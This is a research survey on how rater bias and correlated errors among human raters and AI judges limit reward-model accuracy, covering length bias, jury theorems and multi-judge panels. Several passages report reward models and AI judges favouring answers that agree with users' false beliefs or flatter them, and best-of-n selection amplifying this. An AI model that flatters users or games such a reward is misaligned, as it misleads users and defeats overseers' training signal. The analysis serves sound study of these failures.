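Suppose first that each misleading comparison has its own cause. In one, the worse answer gives a plausible but wrong date, and in another it misquotes a statute that few raters know. Suppose also that the reward model can recognise what usually makes an answer better, but nothing that distinguishes the misleading comparisons. It then treats all comparisons alike. The better answer wins 72% of the labels overall, so the model scores it $\log(0.72/0.28) = 0.94$ higher in every comparison, including those where most raters chose wrongly. A model trained on these raters would outperform any number of them voting together.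 The assumption that it can recognise the better answer is strong, but errors peculiar to single comparisons do behave like noise in this way.

Now suppose the cause is length, and that the better answer is the longer one on the 80% of ordinary comparisons. The model can detect length. Let it add $a$ points for being the better answer and $b$ points for being the longer one. To match the raters, it needs

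$$a + b = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39, \qquad a - b = \log\frac{0.4}{0.6} = -0.41,$$

which gives $a = 0.49$ and $b = 0.90$. Length earns almost twice as many points as quality, and the model ranks the worse answer higher whenever it is the longer. The developers will then be training the language model to write long answers, including on requests unlike any that the raters saw.

Agreement with the user is another feature of this kind. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Producing more candidate responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made the final response more likely to endorse the mistake on those questions and less likely to on the rest.

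The average score also depends on how strongly raters lean, which a count of majorities does not measure. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer the flattering answer in nine pairs out of ten, and only 5% do in the tenth. The flattering answer wins the majority in most pairs, but its average lead in log-odds is $0.9 \times 0.20 - 0.1 \times 2.94 = -0.11$, so the reward model favours correction on average. Shapira and colleagues warn for this reason that a widespread mild bias need not produce a biased reward.

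Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show why a larger labelling project does not dilute a bias that affects only some of its raters. If a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain shifts their preferences by 0.15, the whole pool shifts by 0.03, however many labels there are. Correlation between raters only makes the shift harder to estimate. With clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each, 1,000 raters are as informative as 48 independent ones. These numbers are illustrative. A shift of 0.03 does not change the ranking where 80% of raters favour the better answer, but it turns a 52% preference for that answer into 49%, and a model trained on enough such labels will learn to rank the worse answer higher.

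*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a result that looks like a limit of this sort. Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs barely improved its reward model, while adding checked and selected pairs improved it steadily. But redundant or careless labels would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence of shared shortcuts.

If raters' errors are tied to a feature, developers can correct for them in the model. In the length example, subtracting a fixed number of points from the longer answer makes the ranking right on every comparison if the number is between 0.41 and 1.39. With a smaller penalty, the model still favours longer answers even when they are worse, and with a larger one, it favours short answers even when they are worse. The handbook recommends a length penalty if the correlation between length and score is above 0.3. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar penalty for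 agreeing with a user's false belief, but note that it needs a trustworthy detector of agreement. Both remedies require developers to know which feature is misleading, which they can't learn from the votes alone.

### Whether preferences have a correct answer

This analysis assumes that one answer is better. One could reasonably object that a preference can't be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that pleases one user but seems too long to another.

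According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems require only a standard of correctness that does not depend on who is in the group, what they discuss or how they vote. Preference labels have at least two candidates for such a standard, and the accuracy limit depends on which one is used.

If the right answer is whichever one most of the rater population in fact prefers, the shortcut stops being a mistake. On the misleading comparisons the longer answer becomes the correct one, and raters pick it with probability 0.6. Average competence is 0.76, three raters are right 85% of the time, and the limit is one by definition, apart from comparisons that split the population evenly. More raters always help. (The standard has to be the preference of the whole population. If it were the preference of the people who happened to vote, a majority of any size would be right automatically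 and there would be nothing to prove.)

The quality of this standard depends on the population the raters come from. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares several datasets and finds that raters mostly reward the same traits, with exceptions. For instance, labels from a public arena do not favour polite models, although labels from the other datasets do. If developers want to please users, comparisons on which the raters' majority differs from the users' majority are again misleading.

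Raters may also have no preference. In MultiPref, the dataset with four raters per comparison, about 26% of the individual judgements were ties, which the experiments in *ResponseRank* leave out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people often produce an answer on the spot because the task demands one. Removing the least consistent raters from its data changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. These raters leaned in one direction rather than voting at random, so adding more people like them would strengthen the lean.

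The other standard, which is the natural one for factual questions, is what raters would choose if they were better informed. Someone who prefers a fluent answer presumably would not want it after learning that its central claim is false. Under this standard, the shortcut is a mistake and the limit in the example is 0.80.

The choice is harder for style. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more, so some of the preference for length seems to be genuine. However, people's rankings of the seven surveyed qualities did not predict how much length influenced them. A developer who treats every vote for the longer answer as an error is probably overcorrecting.

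Perhaps neither standard applies to matters of pure taste, in which case a majority label discards real differences between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses the share of raters who chose each answer as the training label. This preserves the disagreement, but if raters rely on the same shortcut, it biases the share as well as the majority vote.

### Spending a fixed budget

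Take the 0.8/0.4 example again and suppose that a developer can pay for 30,000 labels. If the causes of error are peculiar to single comparisons, the reward model needs to estimate how often the better answer wins across many of them. The formula for the effective number of voters shows what repeated labels are worth for this purpose:

| Raters per comparison | Comparisons | Label accuracy | Equivalent number of single labels |
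|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.720 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.787 | 23,900 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 0.817 | 19,900 |
| 11 | 2,727 | 0.840 | 13,200 |

With a fixed number of ratings, using more raters per comparison makes each label more accurate but the whole set less informative. One rater per comparison is therefore the better default for training data if new comparisons are cheap to produce. If the raters' errors come from a common feature, adding raters does not remove them.

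In test sets, unlike training sets, the accuracy of each label matters because no later step averages out the errors. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that on one dataset the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items. Having several raters label each comparison in a modest training sample is also the only way to see how opinion in the population splits.

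Adding a different kind of rater can raise the limit on the majority's accuracy when adding more of the same kind cannot. Suppose some raters do not share the preference for length and are right with probability 0.7 on the misleading comparisons. If they supply more than a third of the votes, a randomly chosen vote on those comparisons is more likely to be right than wrong, and the limit rises from 0.80 to 1. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports a similar result for AI judges that score AI systems. Below a certain number of judges, no number of test questions made the results as reliable as required, and adding a third judge helped more than doubling the number of questions.

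It is hard to know which new raters will make different mistakes from the existing ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that an AI judge's labels cost a tenth as much as human labels and agree with them 85–90% of the time. But that agreement includes shared mistakes, and Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which AI judges and people have the same biases. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes asking users to judge the answers to their own requests, since hired raters may not know the subject. Users know what they wanted, but Shapira and colleagues conjecture that they will reward answers that agree with them more than outsiders would, because a user with a false belief has a reason to like an answer that shares it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

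Better-informed raters help most on the comparisons that existing raters tend to get wrong. Raising competence from 0.4 to 0.55 on the misleading comparisons gives the same average competence as raising it from 0.8 to 0.8375 on the ordinary ones, but the majority of three raters is then right 83.2% of the time instead of 81.4%. If only the ordinary comparisons improve, majority accuracy still approaches 80% as more raters are added. It is therefore more useful to help raters avoid the shortcut, for example with fact-checking or an interface like the one in *DxHF* (2025), which breaks long answers into separate claims and highlights related ones so that raters can compare their content.

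Some of the budget should probably go toward finding out which comparisons are misleading. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies how to divide a budget between cheap preference labels and more expensive records of the true answer. In the example, it takes about 100 misleading comparisons to tell a competence of 0.4 from a coin toss, and experts would have to check about 500 comparisons to find that many. If an expert's verdict costs as much as 20 ordinary labels, these checks would use a third of the budget.

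Developers can construct the pairs instead of searching for them, as Shapira and colleagues did with their endorsing and correcting responses. An editor takes 100 answers known to be good, writes a longer and worse version of each, and mixes the pairs into the raters' ordinary work. One vote per pair is then enough to show whether raters favour length or quality when the two conflict, but not how often such conflicts occur in real requests.

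## Measured correlation among human raters and AI judges

In the example of raters who favour longer answers, the correlation between two raters was 0.13. Researchers have measured the errors of real AI judges and found them about three times as correlated.

### Nine judges, about two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models from seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek) the same questions from three datasets on language inference, a task in which a judge reads two statements and decides how they relate. In MNLI, the main dataset, the first statement may imply the second, contradict it, or do neither. For example, "a man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "a man is making music" and contradicts "the stage is empty". A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer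 as correct. He split each dataset into thirds by how much the people agreed, then drew 1,000 questions from it, with equal numbers from each third.

On MNLI, individual judges were right on 64% to 72% of questions, and on 67.5% on average. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, nearly six times the most that Ladha's guarantee tolerates in a large group of that competence. By the usual formula, the nine judges amount to 2.18 effective ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. (Condorcet's formula gives only 87% for nine voters of that competence, but it assumes two possible answers. With three, independent mistakes often split between the two wrong ones.)

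The judges also failed together far more often than independent judges would. Nine independent judges with these accuracies would all be right on about 29 questions in 1,000 and would almost never all be wrong. These nine were all right on 290 and all wrong on 51. A beta distribution with a competence of 0.675 and a correlation of 0.391 gives 288 and 47, so it fits this panel well. Under this distribution, majority accuracy would be 71% for nine judges and 72% for an unlimited number, so adding more judges of the same kind would gain about one percentage point.

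Kohli repeated the measurement on SNLI, which has the same three answers but different texts, and on AlphaNLI, where a judge picks the better of two hypotheses. Kohli also used 1,000 pairs of answers from Reward-Bench, a test set for reward models in which each pair has a fixed correct verdict. That task is the closest of the four to preference labelling.

| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective number of judges | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted if independent |
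|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Reward-Bench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On Reward-Bench, the majority of the nine judges chose the worse answer in 7.3% of pairs, about 15 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. All nine tended to favor the answer shown first, although their instructions warned against it.

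Rewording the prompt, listing the labels in reverse order, or adding some randomness to the judges' output barely changed the effective number on MNLI, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

Using judges from different companies did not help much either. Two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, while models from different companies averaged 0.39. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the effective number to 1.93. Some pairs were much less correlated, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout at 0.161, but knowing which companies made the models would not have identified these pairs in advance.

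### Difficult questions and doubtful reference answers

Any group of judges will make more mistakes on hard questions, and this alone correlates their errors. Kohli therefore compared the panel with simulated judges who vote independently but have the real judges' error rates for questions of similar difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the hundred people disagreed and grouped the questions into three bands. On MNLI, shared difficulty accounts for 6.8% of the gap between the accuracy predicted under independence and the panel's actual accuracy, or 13.5% with ten bands. In a separate test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions in the same band, which preserves the effect of difficulty but breaks every other link between judges. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

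Difficulty may also explain some of the remaining gap, because human disagreement is only a rough guide to what AI judges find hard. One band may contain both a question that nearly every judge gets right and one that nearly every judge gets wrong, and the simulation gives both the same average error rate. If every question had its own band, the simulated judges would repeat the real votes and the gap would vanish. How much difficulty explains therefore depends on how finely one measures it. Kohli's controls do, however, establish that AI judges fail together on questions that people find easy. On the 179 questions where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

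The reference answers are a more serious weakness, because they are people's majority votes. If a question misleads both people and the AI judges in the same way, Kohli's method counts the judges as right and understates how often they err together. If a question misleads most people but not the judges, the method counts the judges as wrong and overstates how often they err together. Many of the 51 questions on which every judge was marked wrong look debatable rather than misleading. Thirty-six of the 51 came from the third of questions on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no answer had the support of half the people.

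When nearly all models choose the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that was marked wrong, and on six of those seven the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. These cases are few compared with the 160 questions that all 37 models missed. Debatable majority votes among human raters are also unlikely to explain most of Kohli's result, since the correlation was highest on Reward-Bench, where the reference answers don't come from such votes.

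### The same wrong answer

Kohli's correlation measures whether two judges err on the same questions. With more than two options, it also matters whether they pick the same wrong answer, because wrong votes spread across several options rarely outnumber the votes for the right one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the first, where most questions have ten options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, where questions have four options, the figures were 60% and 33%.

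Random choice is a weak baseline because even independent test-takers would converge on the more tempting wrong options. But a tempting wrong option is still a common cause of error, and it can lead the majority to the wrong answer whatever makes it tempting.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often when wrong. More accurate models also did, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. Their regression for the smaller leaderboard implies that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation above average. The newest models in either study date from 2025, and if the pattern holds, more accurate successors will make even more similar mistakes.

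Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' deviations from the human rating had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates the models' shared error, because every deviation is measured from the same human rating, and any quirk in that rating shifts them all in the same direction.

When Kim and colleagues scored models against the answers of another model acting as judge, shared mistakes distorted the scores. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

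### How much confidence a vote margin deserves

People who put a question to several AI models see the votes but not the right answer, so they tend to read confidence from the margin. Sasahara and colleagues work out how much confidence is justified if the voters are independent. If the voters are equally competent and the two answers equally likely beforehand, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it favours by $p/q$, where $q = 1-p$. An answer with $k$ of the $n$ votes therefore has odds of

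$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{2k-n}.$$

The odds that the majority is right are $p/(1-p)$ raised to the power of the vote margin, so they don't depend on the size of the group. With $p = 0.7$, a vote of eight to six gives odds of $(7/3)^2 = 5.4$ to one, or a probability of 84.5%, the same as a vote of two to none. Before the votes are seen, 14 such voters have a 94% chance of being right, so it is correct to be less confident after a narrow vote.

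The formula treats every extra vote as new evidence, which gives the votes too much weight if competence varies between questions. In the earlier mixture, where competence is 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half, a vote of eight to six almost always means that the question is a hard one, and the majority is right with probability 52%, not the 84.5% that the formula gives.

Kohli's results on MNLI show how reliable a real panel's majority was at each vote margin. The table covers the 889 questions on which the judges gave at most two different answers. The beta column is calculated only from the panel's competence and correlation, as if every question had two possible answers.

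| Vote of the nine judges | Questions | Accuracy if independent (Kohli's simulation) | Accuracy from the beta distribution | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | >99.9% | 86% | 90.9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 99.9% | 73% | 78.7% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 99.1% | 65% | 62.9% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 94.4% | 59% | 64.6% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 72.1% | 53% | 46.6% |

If the judges' errors were independent, a vote of eight to one would be wrong about once in 1,000 questions, but it was wrong more than once in five. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with Kohli's estimate of about 0.02% for independent judges. The beta distribution is far from exact, but it comes within seven percentage points of the observed accuracy in every row, so a user who knew the panel's correlation could have had roughly the right confidence.

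Users without reference answers can still look for what Sasahara and colleagues call a dissent deficit, where voters disagree less often than they would if their errors were independent. Independent judges as accurate as Kohli's would be unanimous on about 3% of the MNLI questions, but Kohli's were unanimous on 32%. Easy questions also reduce disagreement, however, so a panel that agrees unusually often may be well informed or may be making the same mistakes.

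### Do weighted votes recover the loss?

Kohli tested three alternatives to a simple majority. The Dawid–Skene method starts with a guess at the right answers and uses it to estimate how often each judge gives each label when a particular answer is correct. It then recalculates the probability of every answer from those estimates and repeats both steps until the results settle. It needs no reference answers, but it assumes that judges err independently once the correct answer is fixed, so when judges share an error, it counts their agreement as evidence for the wrong answer.

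Accuracy weighting weights each judge's vote in proportion to the judge's accuracy on other questions. Correlation weighting gives more weight to judges whose errors overlap least with those of the others. Both methods need reference answers to set the weights. The table shows each method's accuracy relative to the simple majority, in percentage points, with the best single judge for comparison.

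| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Reward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Accuracy weighting | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation weighting | +0.4 | +0.7 | −2.5 | +1.4 |
| Best single judge | −0.2 | +6.5 | +2.5 | +2.8 |

Kohli's main finding is that established methods close at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The best case is Dawid–Skene on AlphaNLI, which recovers 0.8 points of a 7.6-point gap. The 11% figure excludes correlation weighting, which closed 21% of the gap on Reward-Bench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considers it unstable.

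The table contradicts Kohli's further claim that no weighting scheme could do much better with these judges. Following one judge is a weighted vote with all the weight on that judge, and following the best one closes 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on Reward-Bench. Choosing the best judge after seeing the results inflates its score a little, but hardly by 6.5 points over 1,000 questions.

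Weighting votes by accuracy was also a weak test. The judges' accuracies on MNLI are so close that any five outweigh the other four, so the weights could change the outcome only when the votes were tied or split three ways. Even the log-odds weights that are best for independent voters would overturn a five-to-four majority in only one of the 126 ways of dividing these nine judges. A better scheme may exist, but its weights would have to depend on which judges are reliable on which questions.

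Reweighting also can't help if no voter gave the right answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) collected 16 responses to each of 150 questions from each of three models. The majority was right 78.4% of the time, and when it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the responses in only 43% of cases. This was less of a limit for Kohli's judges, who had only three options. At least one judge was right on 229 of the 280 MNLI questions that the panel got wrong.

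### Errors that people share

Kohli reports that people are much less correlated than AI judges. Ten people drawn at random from the hundred amount to 5.8 effective voters on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, which corresponds to correlations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. But the reference answer is the most common one among the same hundred people, so on AlphaNLI, which has two options, at least half of them are right on every question by definition. The human figures reflect how much agreement varies from question to question, and they don't count any mistake that most people make.

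Finding mistakes that raters share requires a right answer that does not come from the raters. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had an AI model write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practising American lawyers to compare them in pairs. The lawyers chose the better document in 66.9% of individual comparisons. Pooling the comparisons for each task produced rankings whose average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908. This is consistent with Condorcet's theorem, but the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so lawyers who merely preferred length would have produced the same ranking.

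To separate the two, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the better one. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The share of judgements favouring the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If competence were the same on every pair, a majority of three lawyers would choose correctly 79% of the time before the change and 41% after.

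The result resembles the invented example in which raters' competence fell from 0.8 to 0.4, but it is less clear-cut. Yang and colleagues point out that the longer versions may contain more useful analysis, in which case some of the lawyers were right to change their minds. The 95% interval for the fall runs from 11 to 41 points, so the true figure after the change could be above or below one half. It is also impossible to count the pairs that most lawyers would get wrong, because only three pairs in the original data were judged by more than one lawyer.

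In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people, mostly professionals, to check an AI model's answers to 15 reasoning questions. The researchers had planted false conclusions in seven of the answers. Participants accepted correct answers 72% to 81% of the time, depending on length. Their estimated probability of rejecting a false answer was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. At the 25% rate, a majority of three independent voters would reject a short false answer only about 15% of the time, and a larger group would do worse. The effect of length is uncertain, because there were only two or three false answers of each length.

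Raters can also choose a false answer without being deceived by it. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 participants each made five choices between a false answer and a true but uninformative one, and chose the false one 68% of the time. They then had to judge whether sentences from their preferred answer were true, and 85% of those who had chosen the false answer judged correctly. They may have been voting for the more informative answer, or may not have checked anything until asked. Similarly, the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

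In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues showed crowd workers a user's mistaken belief and two responses, one that agreed persuasively and one that explained the mistake. Five workers, who could not look anything up, voted on each of 266 misconceptions. They tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. On the hardest ones, a reward model trained on human and AI judgements preferred the response that agreed with the user 45% of the time.

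Raters show a weaker preference for agreeable responses in everyday preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to grade how far each response in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. Ties were common, but where the two responses differed, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF (rated by crowdworkers), 59% in Chatbot Arena (rated by members of the public), and 52% in Community Alignment (rated by people recruited in five countries). Much of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user's factual claim was true.

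When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred response in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable than its rival 23 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In Community Alignment, the difference was −2 points. The datasets also gave raters different instructions and different responses to compare, so differences among the raters may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is evidence against the idea that flattery misleads all raters in the same way, and it suggests that the choice of raters matters more than their number.

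AI judges may not correct these human errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares human preferences with those of reward models and AI judges, using responses altered to be longer, vaguer, heavier in jargon or more flattering. The reward models favoured agreeable responses about as much as people did, and the AI judges favoured vague and flattering responses more than people did.
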